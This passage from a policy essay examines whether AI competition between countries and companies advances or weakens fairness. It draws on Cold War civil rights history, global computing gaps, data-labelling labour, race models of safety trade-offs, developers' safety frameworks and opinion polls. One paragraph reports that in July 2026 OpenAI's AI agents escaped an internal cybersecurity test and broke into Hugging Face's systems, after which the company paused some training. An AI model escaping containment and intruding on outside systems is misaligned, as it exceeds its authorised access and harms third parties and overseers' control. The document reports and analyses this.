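A more ambitious argument, drawn from the Cold War, is that competition can make a government fairer than it would otherwise be. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Supreme Court would declare school segregation unconstitutional in 1954. Its lawyers wrote that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made friendly countries doubt America's commitment to democracy. They quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination a constant embarrassment in foreign relations.

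In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the historian Mary Dudziak used diplomatic records to show how seriously officials took this problem. American embassies reported home on foreign coverage of lynchings and segregation. Within an hour of the *Brown* ruling, the government's Voice of America radio service began broadcasting the news abroad, eventually in 34 languages.

Dudziak's history also shows the limits of reform for the sake of reputation. The government wanted to tell the world a story of steady progress, so it punished some Black Americans who contradicted it. The State Department revoked the singer Paul Robeson's passport in 1950. A symbolic victory could improve America's image long before it changed many lives. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. That share rose quickly only after Congress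 in 1964 let the government withhold money from segregated schools.

Rivalry also opened universities to more people. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for low-interest student loans, fellowships, and better teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. The political scientist Deondra Rose has found that the loans helped many women go to university. The government widened opportunity because it wanted more trained people. An AI programme that paid for technical education or gave poorer universities computing power could also widen opportunity, but it would not stop a biased model from rejecting job applicants.

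### Interest convergence

In 1980, the legal scholar Derrick Bell argued that Black Americans win advances towards equality only when those advances also serve the interests of white people, especially those with power. He called this principle interest convergence and identified three such interests in *Brown*. Ending segregation would help the United States compete with communism for support in poorer countries, reassure Black veterans who had fought for freedom abroad and come home to discrimination, and help the South industrialise. Bell predicted that support for a remedy would fade once it threatened the status of better-off white people.

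Justin Driver, a law professor, objected in 2011 that the theory treats Black and white Americans as two groups that each have a single set of interests. Driver also thought it gave too little credit to the people who fought for change and was nearly impossible to disprove, since someone can find a white interest behind almost any reform. The history of *Brown* supports the point about credit. Lawyers from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had spent years building the case against segregation before the Justice Department, which had a Cold War reason to support them, filed its brief.

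The same rivalry also harmed people whose land or labour the government needed for weapons. From the 1940s, companies mined uranium on the Navajo Nation for the American nuclear programme and employed many Navajo men underground. Public Health Service doctors began studying uranium miners in 1950. To get into the mines, they agreed not to warn the workers about the danger of radiation. Many miners later died of lung cancer, and Congress didn't apologise or offer compensation until 1990.

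The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958 in the Marshall Islands, which it administered on behalf of the United Nations. The largest, on March 1, 1954, eleven weeks before the Court ruled in *Brown*, dropped radioactive fallout on the people of Rongelap Atoll. Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations that spring to stop the tests, so the injustice had a foreign audience, but the United States continued testing for four more years.

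The government's treatment of these groups depended partly on what it needed from them. Ending school segregation improved its standing abroad and did not require giving up any missiles. Protecting the miners and islanders would have meant spending more on uranium, delaying tests or finding another site. Black Americans also had a national movement and, outside the South, votes that politicians wanted, while the Marshallese had no vote in American elections.

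### What would have to hold for AI

Most of the injustices AI causes are like segregation in that the leading country doesn't need them. The power plants and data centres that developers use are more like uranium, because a rule protecting the people nearby could slow the race.

Competition also has to give the leader a reason to care what others think. The United States has one, because it wants foreign governments and companies to choose American AI. A Nigerian bank would have good reason to reject a face-recognition system that often misidentified dark-skinned customers, and a vendor that fixed the problem for the bank might also improve the product for Black Americans. But the bank has little reason to ask how an American landlord screens tenants. Foreign buyers' concerns therefore help Americans most when companies sell the same systems at home and abroad.

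The audience would also have to see the injustice. In 1957, newspapers around the world printed photographs of white crowds threatening Black students in Little Rock, Arkansas, but an automated rejection leaves no such picture. Even though New York required employers to publish their audits, researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them. Better disclosure rules would help foreign customers and American voters put pressure on companies.

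The pressure on the United States to be fair also depends on its rival's reputation. Soviet officials could claim to stand for racial equality, and many people in newly independent countries took the claim seriously. China regularly publishes reports criticising racism in the United States, but its use of AI to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, makes it a less convincing critic. American officials can therefore present their country's AI as the fairer choice without making it fairer.

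Finally, officials have to believe that fairness helps them compete. The Justice Department's lawyers believed this in 1952, but in 2026 their successors called laws like Colorado's a threat to national security. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that a race could instead reward countries for open institutions, the rule of law and economic equality, because they need these to use AI well. It also warns that governments may treat ethical principles as a way to get ahead rather than as ends in themselves. Bell's theory suggests that a government that protects people from biased AI to impress foreign customers would have less reason to continue once those customers have bought the product.

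## Countries and communities outside the lead

Many of the foreign customers that American companies hope to win live in countries that build little advanced AI. People there disagree about what justice requires. Some want their countries to catch up, with their own computing power, AI models in their own languages and a say in international standards. Others think that in a race on rich countries' terms, those countries will take labour, minerals and data from poorer ones and give little back, as colonial empires did. In a related dispute in Canada, Black scholars say a government that wants to climb the rankings has left them out.

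### The gap between countries

According to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, 100 companies account for more than 40% of the world's business spending on research and development. The United States and China hold about two-thirds of patents in frontier technologies, which include AI. In 2023 private investors put about $1.4 billion into AI companies in India, roughly a fiftieth of what they put into American ones.

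Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but only 0.6% of its data centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). Per person, that is about a thirtieth of the world average. Google's public list of sites for its own AI chips includes none in Africa, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026). An African company that needs the largest clusters has to send its data abroad, which adds transfer costs, delays and legal work.

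UNCTAD also counts 118 countries with no representation in AI governance. The figure matches a UN advisory body's 2024 review, which found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven rich countries had joined all of them. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

Critics argue it is unjust that people in poorer countries live with AI systems they had no part in designing, under standards their governments had no part in setting, and sometimes do the worst-paid work needed to build those systems. A gap in computing power isn't automatically unjust, since countries differ in many things.

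### Catching up as justice

Awonusi (2026) argues in *The grid inside the grid* that African researchers and firms can't take a meaningful part in AI "if they must rent every unit of computing power from servers abroad". In March 2026 Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, announced a South African "AI factory", a data centre full of Nvidia chips. The company promised that data would stay in Africa and that developers could build models for local languages.

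Language affects the price of AI as well as its quality. Language models split text into fragments called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Developers choose the fragments from text that is mostly English, so an English word may be one token while a word in a less common language is split into many. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could need up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others. Speakers of those languages pay more for the same answer and can fit less text into each request. Newer models have narrowed the difference.

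Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, describes its work as "for Africans, by Africans". In Latin America, Chile's national AI centre led the development of Latam-GPT, a model trained on texts from across the region. Its developers started from Meta's Llama, which anyone could download, because training a large model from scratch would have cost far more than they had. India had made more than 38,000 AI chips available to its researchers and start-ups by early 2026, while xAI had about 200,000 at a single site in Memphis in 2025.

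These projects won't put Chile or India ahead of the United States, but they can be useful without doing so. Only one country can be first, but a Ugandan farmer can get good advice in Luganda whichever country that is. The argument for catching up is strongest when a country wants enough computing power to meet a need of its own, and weaker when governments compete for data centres for their own sake. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that AI was a central topic when African leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026.

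A local data centre can also leave local people worse off. Awonusi warns that the electricity deals behind AI factories may create "private power islands inside public systems", with reliable power for the servers and blackouts outside. Kenya has already run into the problem. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, announced plans for a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria costing more than $1 billion. By June 2026 the plan had become a case study in the limits of power supply and public policy, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). In August Africa Confidential reported that a flagship Kenyan project had been suspended and pointed to the gap between such ambitions and what African grids can supply.

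### The colonial critique

The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western technology monopolies seek to dominate as the old colonial powers did, but are driven by corporate agendas rather than governments. Nick Couldry and the Mexican-born scholar Ulises Mejias argue more broadly in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that historical colonialism took land and labour, and that "data colonialism" appropriates human life by turning it into data from which companies profit.

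On this view, catching up is the wrong aim because rich countries have already decided what counts as progress. Chatham House similarly says the race favours "a narrow, predominantly Western vision of technological progress" built on raw scale. Several AI indexes are also skewed because they count journal citations, which can under-represent researchers in the global South, and LinkedIn profiles, which are much less common in some regions than in others.

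Data labelling is the critics' best-documented example. To train a chatbot to refuse to describe child abuse, a developer needs thousands of examples that someone has read and marked as abusive. OpenAI bought this work from Sama, a company with staff in Nairobi. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour and that the labellers took home about $1.32 to $2, or 11–16% of the fee. Some labellers described lasting distress from what they had read. Sama said the fee also covered premises, benefits and supervisors, and that its jobs had helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

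Both accounts can be true, because a job can be better than the alternatives and still pay a small share of what the work is worth to the buyer. Labellers have little power to ask for higher pay because companies can move the work elsewhere. Scale AI, an American company, recruited heavily in Venezuela while its economy was collapsing, and in March 2024 the company's labelling platform abruptly stopped operating in Kenya. The same year, a bill in Kenya's Senate proposed making local outsourcing firms, rather than their foreign clients, responsible for workers' claims. Its sponsor wanted to attract more outsourcing jobs. Competition for outsourced AI work can therefore weaken protections, much as competition to lead the industry can.

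The evidence on mining is less specific to AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo is a leading source of tantalum, a metal used in capacitors for electronics. In 2024 the M23 rebel group captured the mines at Rubaya, which produce roughly 15% of the world's supply, and UN experts estimated that the group was collecting about $800,000 a month in taxes on the trade. AI servers add to demand for tantalum, but they are not the main cause of the abuse, because phones, cars and ordinary computers use the metal too and the fighting in eastern Congo began decades before the AI boom.

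Residents in Chile successfully refused a developer's terms. Google planned a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, with a permit to draw up to 169 litres of water a second during a long drought. Residents campaigned against it, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to take account of climate change. Google then said it would restart the process with an air-cooled design. A colony could not have done this to an imperial power, so the comparison with colonialism has limits. It fits best where workers and residents have no court that a foreign company must obey.

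### What India's summit promised

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series of global summits and the first in the global South. Its declaration called for "democratising" AI resources, and Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes it as saying that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that the United States and China were among the first signatories. The number of signatory countries and organisations later passed 90.

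So many governments could agree to the declaration because it required very little of them. Its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. In a separate announcement, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, AI companies made voluntary commitments to produce evidence on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. The language testing could help people whom English-language tests overlook, if companies publish the results. Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". India attracted about $200 billion in investment pledges.

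Countries that wanted a say in setting AI standards had more success at the UN. A few days before the summit, the General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. No country may have more than two nationals on the panel, so researchers from poorer countries make up a much larger share of it than they do of the industry. The panel can assess evidence but can't regulate anyone. The UN also planned a Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that July, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) argued that this meeting would determine whether the principles agreed in Delhi became enforceable standards.

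Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the summit on behalf of the American delegation that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He offered American technology instead.

### Buying from rivals

The White House ordered a programme in July 2025 to export the "full stack" of American AI, from chips to applications. Companies that win a place get federal loans, government investment and faster export licences, according to Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025). Groups of companies submitted 78 applications before the first round closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, notes that the White House means only China when it talks about stopping countries from turning to "rivals".

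China's most effective offer is AI models that are free to download. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and adapt the models. GPPi describes recent ones as competing near the technological frontier. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, used Alibaba's Qwen models to build Sunflower, which works in 31 Ugandan languages. Once Sunbird had the files, Alibaba could not raise the price or switch the model off. Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated that people in Africa used the Chinese model DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions.

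Running free model weights still requires expensive chips, so the weights help an organisation that already has some computing power more than one that has none. Chinese models also tend to avoid or distort subjects that the Chinese government censors. A developer who notices these problems can correct some of them by retraining a downloaded model.

The argument for letting America and China compete as suppliers is that it gives poorer countries bargaining power they lacked before. IFP, a Washington think tank, urges the American government to offer smaller packages because developing countries are "important as future customers and potential footholds for Chinese competitors". Without Chinese competition, American companies would have less reason to design anything for a country that can't afford a giant data centre. A health ministry could use the same bargaining power to demand that suppliers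 disclose error rates for its own population, or that patients' data stay in the country.

A ministry choosing between rival suppliers has the most leverage before it signs. Suppose an American company offers hospital software for $8 million a year and a Chinese rival offers it for $6 million. The ministry persuades the American company to match the lower price, then moves its records and trains its staff. If switching would now cost $5 million, the company can raise its prices by almost that much in total over the rest of the contract, and the ministry still won't save money by leaving. Supporters of the export programme are counting on this kind of dependence. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest ecosystem will win, and praises the "commercial moat" that Nvidia created by tying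 its chips to its own software.

A supplier may also make a customer choose sides. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Rivalry therefore helps buyers who can mix suppliers and reject a deal. A small country with one data centre, one foreign lender and no engineers to run a downloaded model benefits much less.

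### Canada's task force

Canada is richer and better represented than any of these countries, but its government also fears falling behind. When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy in June 2026, his office said Canada was "among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) compares the country with its peers throughout, placing it 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%.

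Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, appointed a task force in September 2025 to advise on the national AI strategy and gave it about a month. The law professor Teresa Scassa called its membership "skewed towards industry voices" (Karadeglija, 2025, *Experts say Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry*). Civil liberties and human rights groups rejected the whole consultation in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025).

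None of the 27 members was Black. Gideon Christian, who studies racial bias in AI at the University of Calgary, writes in Policy Options (2025) that he asked Solomon's office about this and was told it had "not received confirmation" that any member identified as Black. On October 15, 60 Black academics, professionals and allies wrote to Carney and Solomon asking for members with relevant expertise. The government added a Black law student the same day. In CBA National's *'A clear act of tokenism'*, Christian said this was "not really representation". He refused to take part in the consultation.

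Black Canadians have specific reasons to want a say in AI policy. *Black Futures by Design* (Effoduh, 2026), a report on a conference of 70 experts, describes how two Somali women, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, had their refugee status threatened after officials matched their faces to those of Kenyan travellers. The Federal Court overturned the decision against them in 2022, partly because officials had not been required to explain how they compared the photographs. Christian knows of at least eight such cases. Someone who had worked on these cases could have told the task force why people need to know when software has identified them.

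The government has answered the criticism only in general terms. Before the scholars wrote their letter, a spokesperson for Solomon said that the task force had "a diverse group of folks from across Canada as well as across sectors", according to CKOM. In the strategy, the government credits a "28-member" task force and more than 11,000 public submissions. It acknowledges that AI harms some groups disproportionately, and promises to protect vulnerable people from algorithmic bias and to address the barriers facing racialized communities.

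The race probably explains part of what happened. A one-month deadline favours people officials already know, and Solomon had said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". But Christian's evidence suggests that competition wasn't the only cause. In *A troubling pattern*, Christian makes the same complaint about a federal council on rights and equality, which also started without a Black member and had nothing to do with the AI race. Christian had also watched the parliamentary hearings on an earlier bill to regulate AI and found no serious discussion of racial bias.

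That bill died in early 2025, and DLA Piper (2026) sees no sign that the government will revive anything like it. Effoduh wants firmer rules for the government's own systems. Independent reviewers would test the riskiest ones for racial disparities before use, departments would publish the results, and any system with a large enough disparity would be suspended automatically. A permanent Black advisory council could make public recommendations that the minister would have to answer in writing. Conference participants also worried that compliance costs would drive out small Black-owned businesses, and asked for lighter requirements for small firms and money to help meet them.

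## Whether competition weakens the will to constrain AI

Critics of the AI race think competitors drop precautions they would otherwise keep. Formal models show how that could happen, but they mostly concern disasters that would hurt the competitors themselves. Biased software mostly hurts other people, so its makers have less reason to take precautions. Companies' safety policies and public opinion polls give some evidence of how developers and voters respond to competition.

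### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

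A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. *e* ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The expected cost is ε/*n*, because the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and would then be ε more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

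*s* = μ/(*en*)

The teams choose complete safety if μ is at least *en*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. More teams or more enmity reduces safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

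| Teams | Enmity | No skill levels known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's skill than when they know neither. If everyone's skill is public, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, and drops them when a rival is close behind. If teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the biggest risks. More teams usually mean more danger, but in this case they can reduce it because a weak team is less likely to win. When μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

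### When a laggard holds back

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, presents a second model, in which two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may learn more over time. In each period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level it can deploy safely. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

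Suppose two states are tied at the second level and both plan to wait until the technology is safe. Each has an even chance of losing, so the expected loss from waiting is *e*/2. If one deploys the weaker version now, it has a 14% chance of ending the race, including a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Deploying reduces the expected loss by 0.14 × *e*/2 but adds 0.01 for the risk of disaster, so it is worthwhile only if *e* is above about 0.14. Below that level of enmity, both states wait.

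According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that has fallen behind also avoids cutting corners on safety if its enmity toward its rival is only moderate, because losing isn't bad enough to justify the risk. It does the same if its technology is so weak that it would probably lose anyway. Stafford and colleagues think Britain, for example, would be unlikely to take such risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

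A laggard in the AI race is dangerous when it is hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning. If it catches up, the race can become safer, because it can then get the same performance from a version of its AI that it understands better. But if a laggard has been holding back from deploying AI, catching up can make the race more dangerous, because it may then start deploying.

Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, neither deploys that version before the technology is fully safe. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Bias audits could have a similar effect if a good result persuaded employers to use software for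 decisions they had left to people.

The behaviour in both models follows from assumptions, so they can't show what real companies or governments do. They do show that competition doesn't always make competitors reckless. Recklessness also depends on how much competitors dislike losing and how much speed they gain by dropping a precaution. Dropping a bias test that runs alongside other work would save a developer little time, so a developer in these models would have little temptation to skip it.

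### When someone else bears the harm

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take precautions because a disaster would hurt them too. If a disaster did not harm the winner, the ε/*n* term would disappear and even slight enmity would reduce safety to zero. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, and the main results held. Discrimination, by contrast, mainly harms people other than those who cause it. When a screening model wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant loses the job, while the vendor and employer may never notice.

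An invented example shows what this does to incentives. Two firms sell hiring software and compete for a prize of 100. Testing for bias slows a firm down slightly. The table gives each firm's expected winnings, with firm A's first:

| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Firm A skips** | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |

Firm A gains 10 by skipping the test, whatever firm B does. Firm B is in the same position, so both skip unless the expected penalty exceeds 10. When both skip, neither gains an advantage, and applicants still suffer the bias. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if that chance is 5%, the fine must exceed 200, twice the value of the prize.

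If a rule requires both firms to test and the penalty for skipping is large enough, both switch from skipping to testing. Each still expects 50, and applicants get tested software. A firm that wanted to test anyway benefits most, because it no longer loses 10 to a less careful rival.

The example differs from a race towards disaster, in which teams that might all die in an accident share an interest in slowing down together. These two firms expect 50 each whether they both test or both skip testing, and if testing costs money, they would prefer that neither did it. They have little reason to ask for the rule, so pressure for it has to come from applicants, customers, courts or voters.

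If firm B is foreign and the rule doesn't reach it, firm A tests and expects 40, while B skips the test and expects 60. Firm A can then truthfully tell its government that the rule helps a foreign rival. But the government can apply the rule to everyone who sells hiring software in its market, including B, which brings both firms back to 50 there and leaves A at a disadvantage only in other countries. The disadvantage may also be much smaller than 10. If testing costs A only 1, the government can offset it cheaply, for example by paying for the test.

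### What companies promise if rivals are careless

Some leading developers have written down how they would respond to a less careful rival. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

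The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful developer influence how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards but doesn't show that the company has done so.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its old policy committed it to pausing development if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

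The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead.** When it has or is about to have a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
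- **If all relevant competitors are careful.** When every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- **If one competitor finds a better safeguard.** When Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay a model.

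The first commitment resembles the position of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, who has room for precautions only while ahead. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic weakened a promise and named its rivals as a reason. This is some of the best available evidence of a race dynamic, but it doesn't prove that competition was the main cause, because blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It also added some constraints, including regular reports on risk and a plan for outside experts to review them.

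Other evidence is weaker. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews after GPT-4, its main model of 2023. Competition increased over the same period, but better testing software or more experienced staff could also have shortened the reviews. An outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped and why to separate these causes.

OpenAI has also slowed down while its rivals were close. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company paused some of its most advanced training (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached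 the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework but was still using it on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, called for collective action by developers and government intervention to pace advanced AI. The models would predict this response to a danger that also threatens the competitors. The break-in had compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems and embarrassed it publicly, whereas a biased hiring model would be unlikely to do either.

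### Why discrimination doesn't stop a release

Neither company's framework makes discrimination a reason to withhold a model. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked danger must also be "net new", meaning people could not have caused it with tools available in about 2021. Employers were already using biased screening software then, so even widespread discrimination would probably fail that test.

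OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also studies bias in its products, but outside this framework. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, and the company handles other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. Both companies can therefore look for discrimination and try to reduce it, but these policies don't require them to delay a release if they find it.

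Competition probably didn't cause this omission, because discrimination was also missing from both companies' original frameworks in 2023. Developers have a reasonable argument for leaving it out, since a general model's effect on job applicants depends on how an employer uses it. But if developers leave the testing to employers, and employers assume developers have done it, applicants may be screened by software that nobody has checked for discrimination.

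In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, which includes the use of AI to manipulate political views, from its framework because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. This is the closest example of a company removing a social harm. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. Competition may have encouraged the company to narrow its framework, but its stated reason was that persuasion needed solutions across society.

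### What transparency scores show

Outsiders can check a company's promises only if it publishes enough information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

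The drop after 2024 fits the idea that competition makes companies secretive. But the researchers added harder questions and new companies in 2025, so part of the drop comes from changes to the index. The average also rose between October 2023 and May 2024, when competition was already growing quickly. Midjourney, which isn't competing to build general AI, scored as badly as xAI, and IBM may disclose more because its business customers ask for it.

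A developer's transparency score doesn't show whether its models are fair, because an open developer can publish bad results and a secretive one may have run careful tests. Low disclosure about how people use models still hinders anyone investigating discrimination, because it hides which employers, lenders and agencies rely on them.

### What voters say about the trade-off

Politicians might resist pressure to loosen AI rules if voters cared more about the rules than about American leadership in AI. Whether polls show this preference depends on the question asked. RAND (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025) and Pew Research Center (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026) asked people how important American leadership was. Swartz (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026) describes a survey by the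 polling firm Change Research in which people had to choose between leadership and rules.

| Poll | People surveyed | Question | Result | Who commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or more; 37% chose 10 | RAND itself |
| Pew | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the leader in developing AI? | 43% said extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all | Pew itself |
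| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules | No outside client named |

The RAND and Pew figures don't show that support for leadership fell from 72% to 43%. A score of 6 out of 10 on RAND's scale could mean "somewhat important", and 77% of Pew's sample considered leadership at least that important. RAND went beyond its results when it wrote that the public seemed to agree that winning should be "a top national priority", because the results it published don't compare leadership with any other goal, and people can easily call several things important.

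Change Research's question is closer to the choice that supporters of deregulation describe. In its March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, majorities supported both keeping America's lead and adopting stricter rules, even if the rules made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China. But Swartz's article gives no percentages for the forced choice, so the size of the majority is unknown. The question also describes losing the lead only as a possibility, so voters who doubt that rules would help China can choose them without giving up anything they value.

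The sponsor matters too. Change Research works for Democratic candidates and progressive groups, although Swartz's article names no client for this survey. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition representing musicians, actors and writers, commissioned another poll, reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). The coalition's members want copyright protection from AI companies, so they had an interest in the result. The poll found more support for guardrails and copyright than for the belief that American technological leadership over China is important, but it doesn't show which of these people would give up for the other.

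### Whether race framing changes minds

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by GovAI researchers, describes an experiment on how different messages about an arms race affect people's views. The researchers randomly assigned some Americans to read one of three short news articles. The first called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk to warn that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of humanity.

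Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions. It reduced agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%, according to the report. The nationalist article had little effect, which suggests that a single appeal to competition doesn't easily win people over. However, everyone in the experiment, including people who read no article, first read that "an AI arms race is beginning", so the experiment could compare messages about a race but couldn't measure the effect of describing AI as a race in the first place. Its questions also covered only military spending and cooperation with China, not hiring or lending.

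For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in December 2025. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

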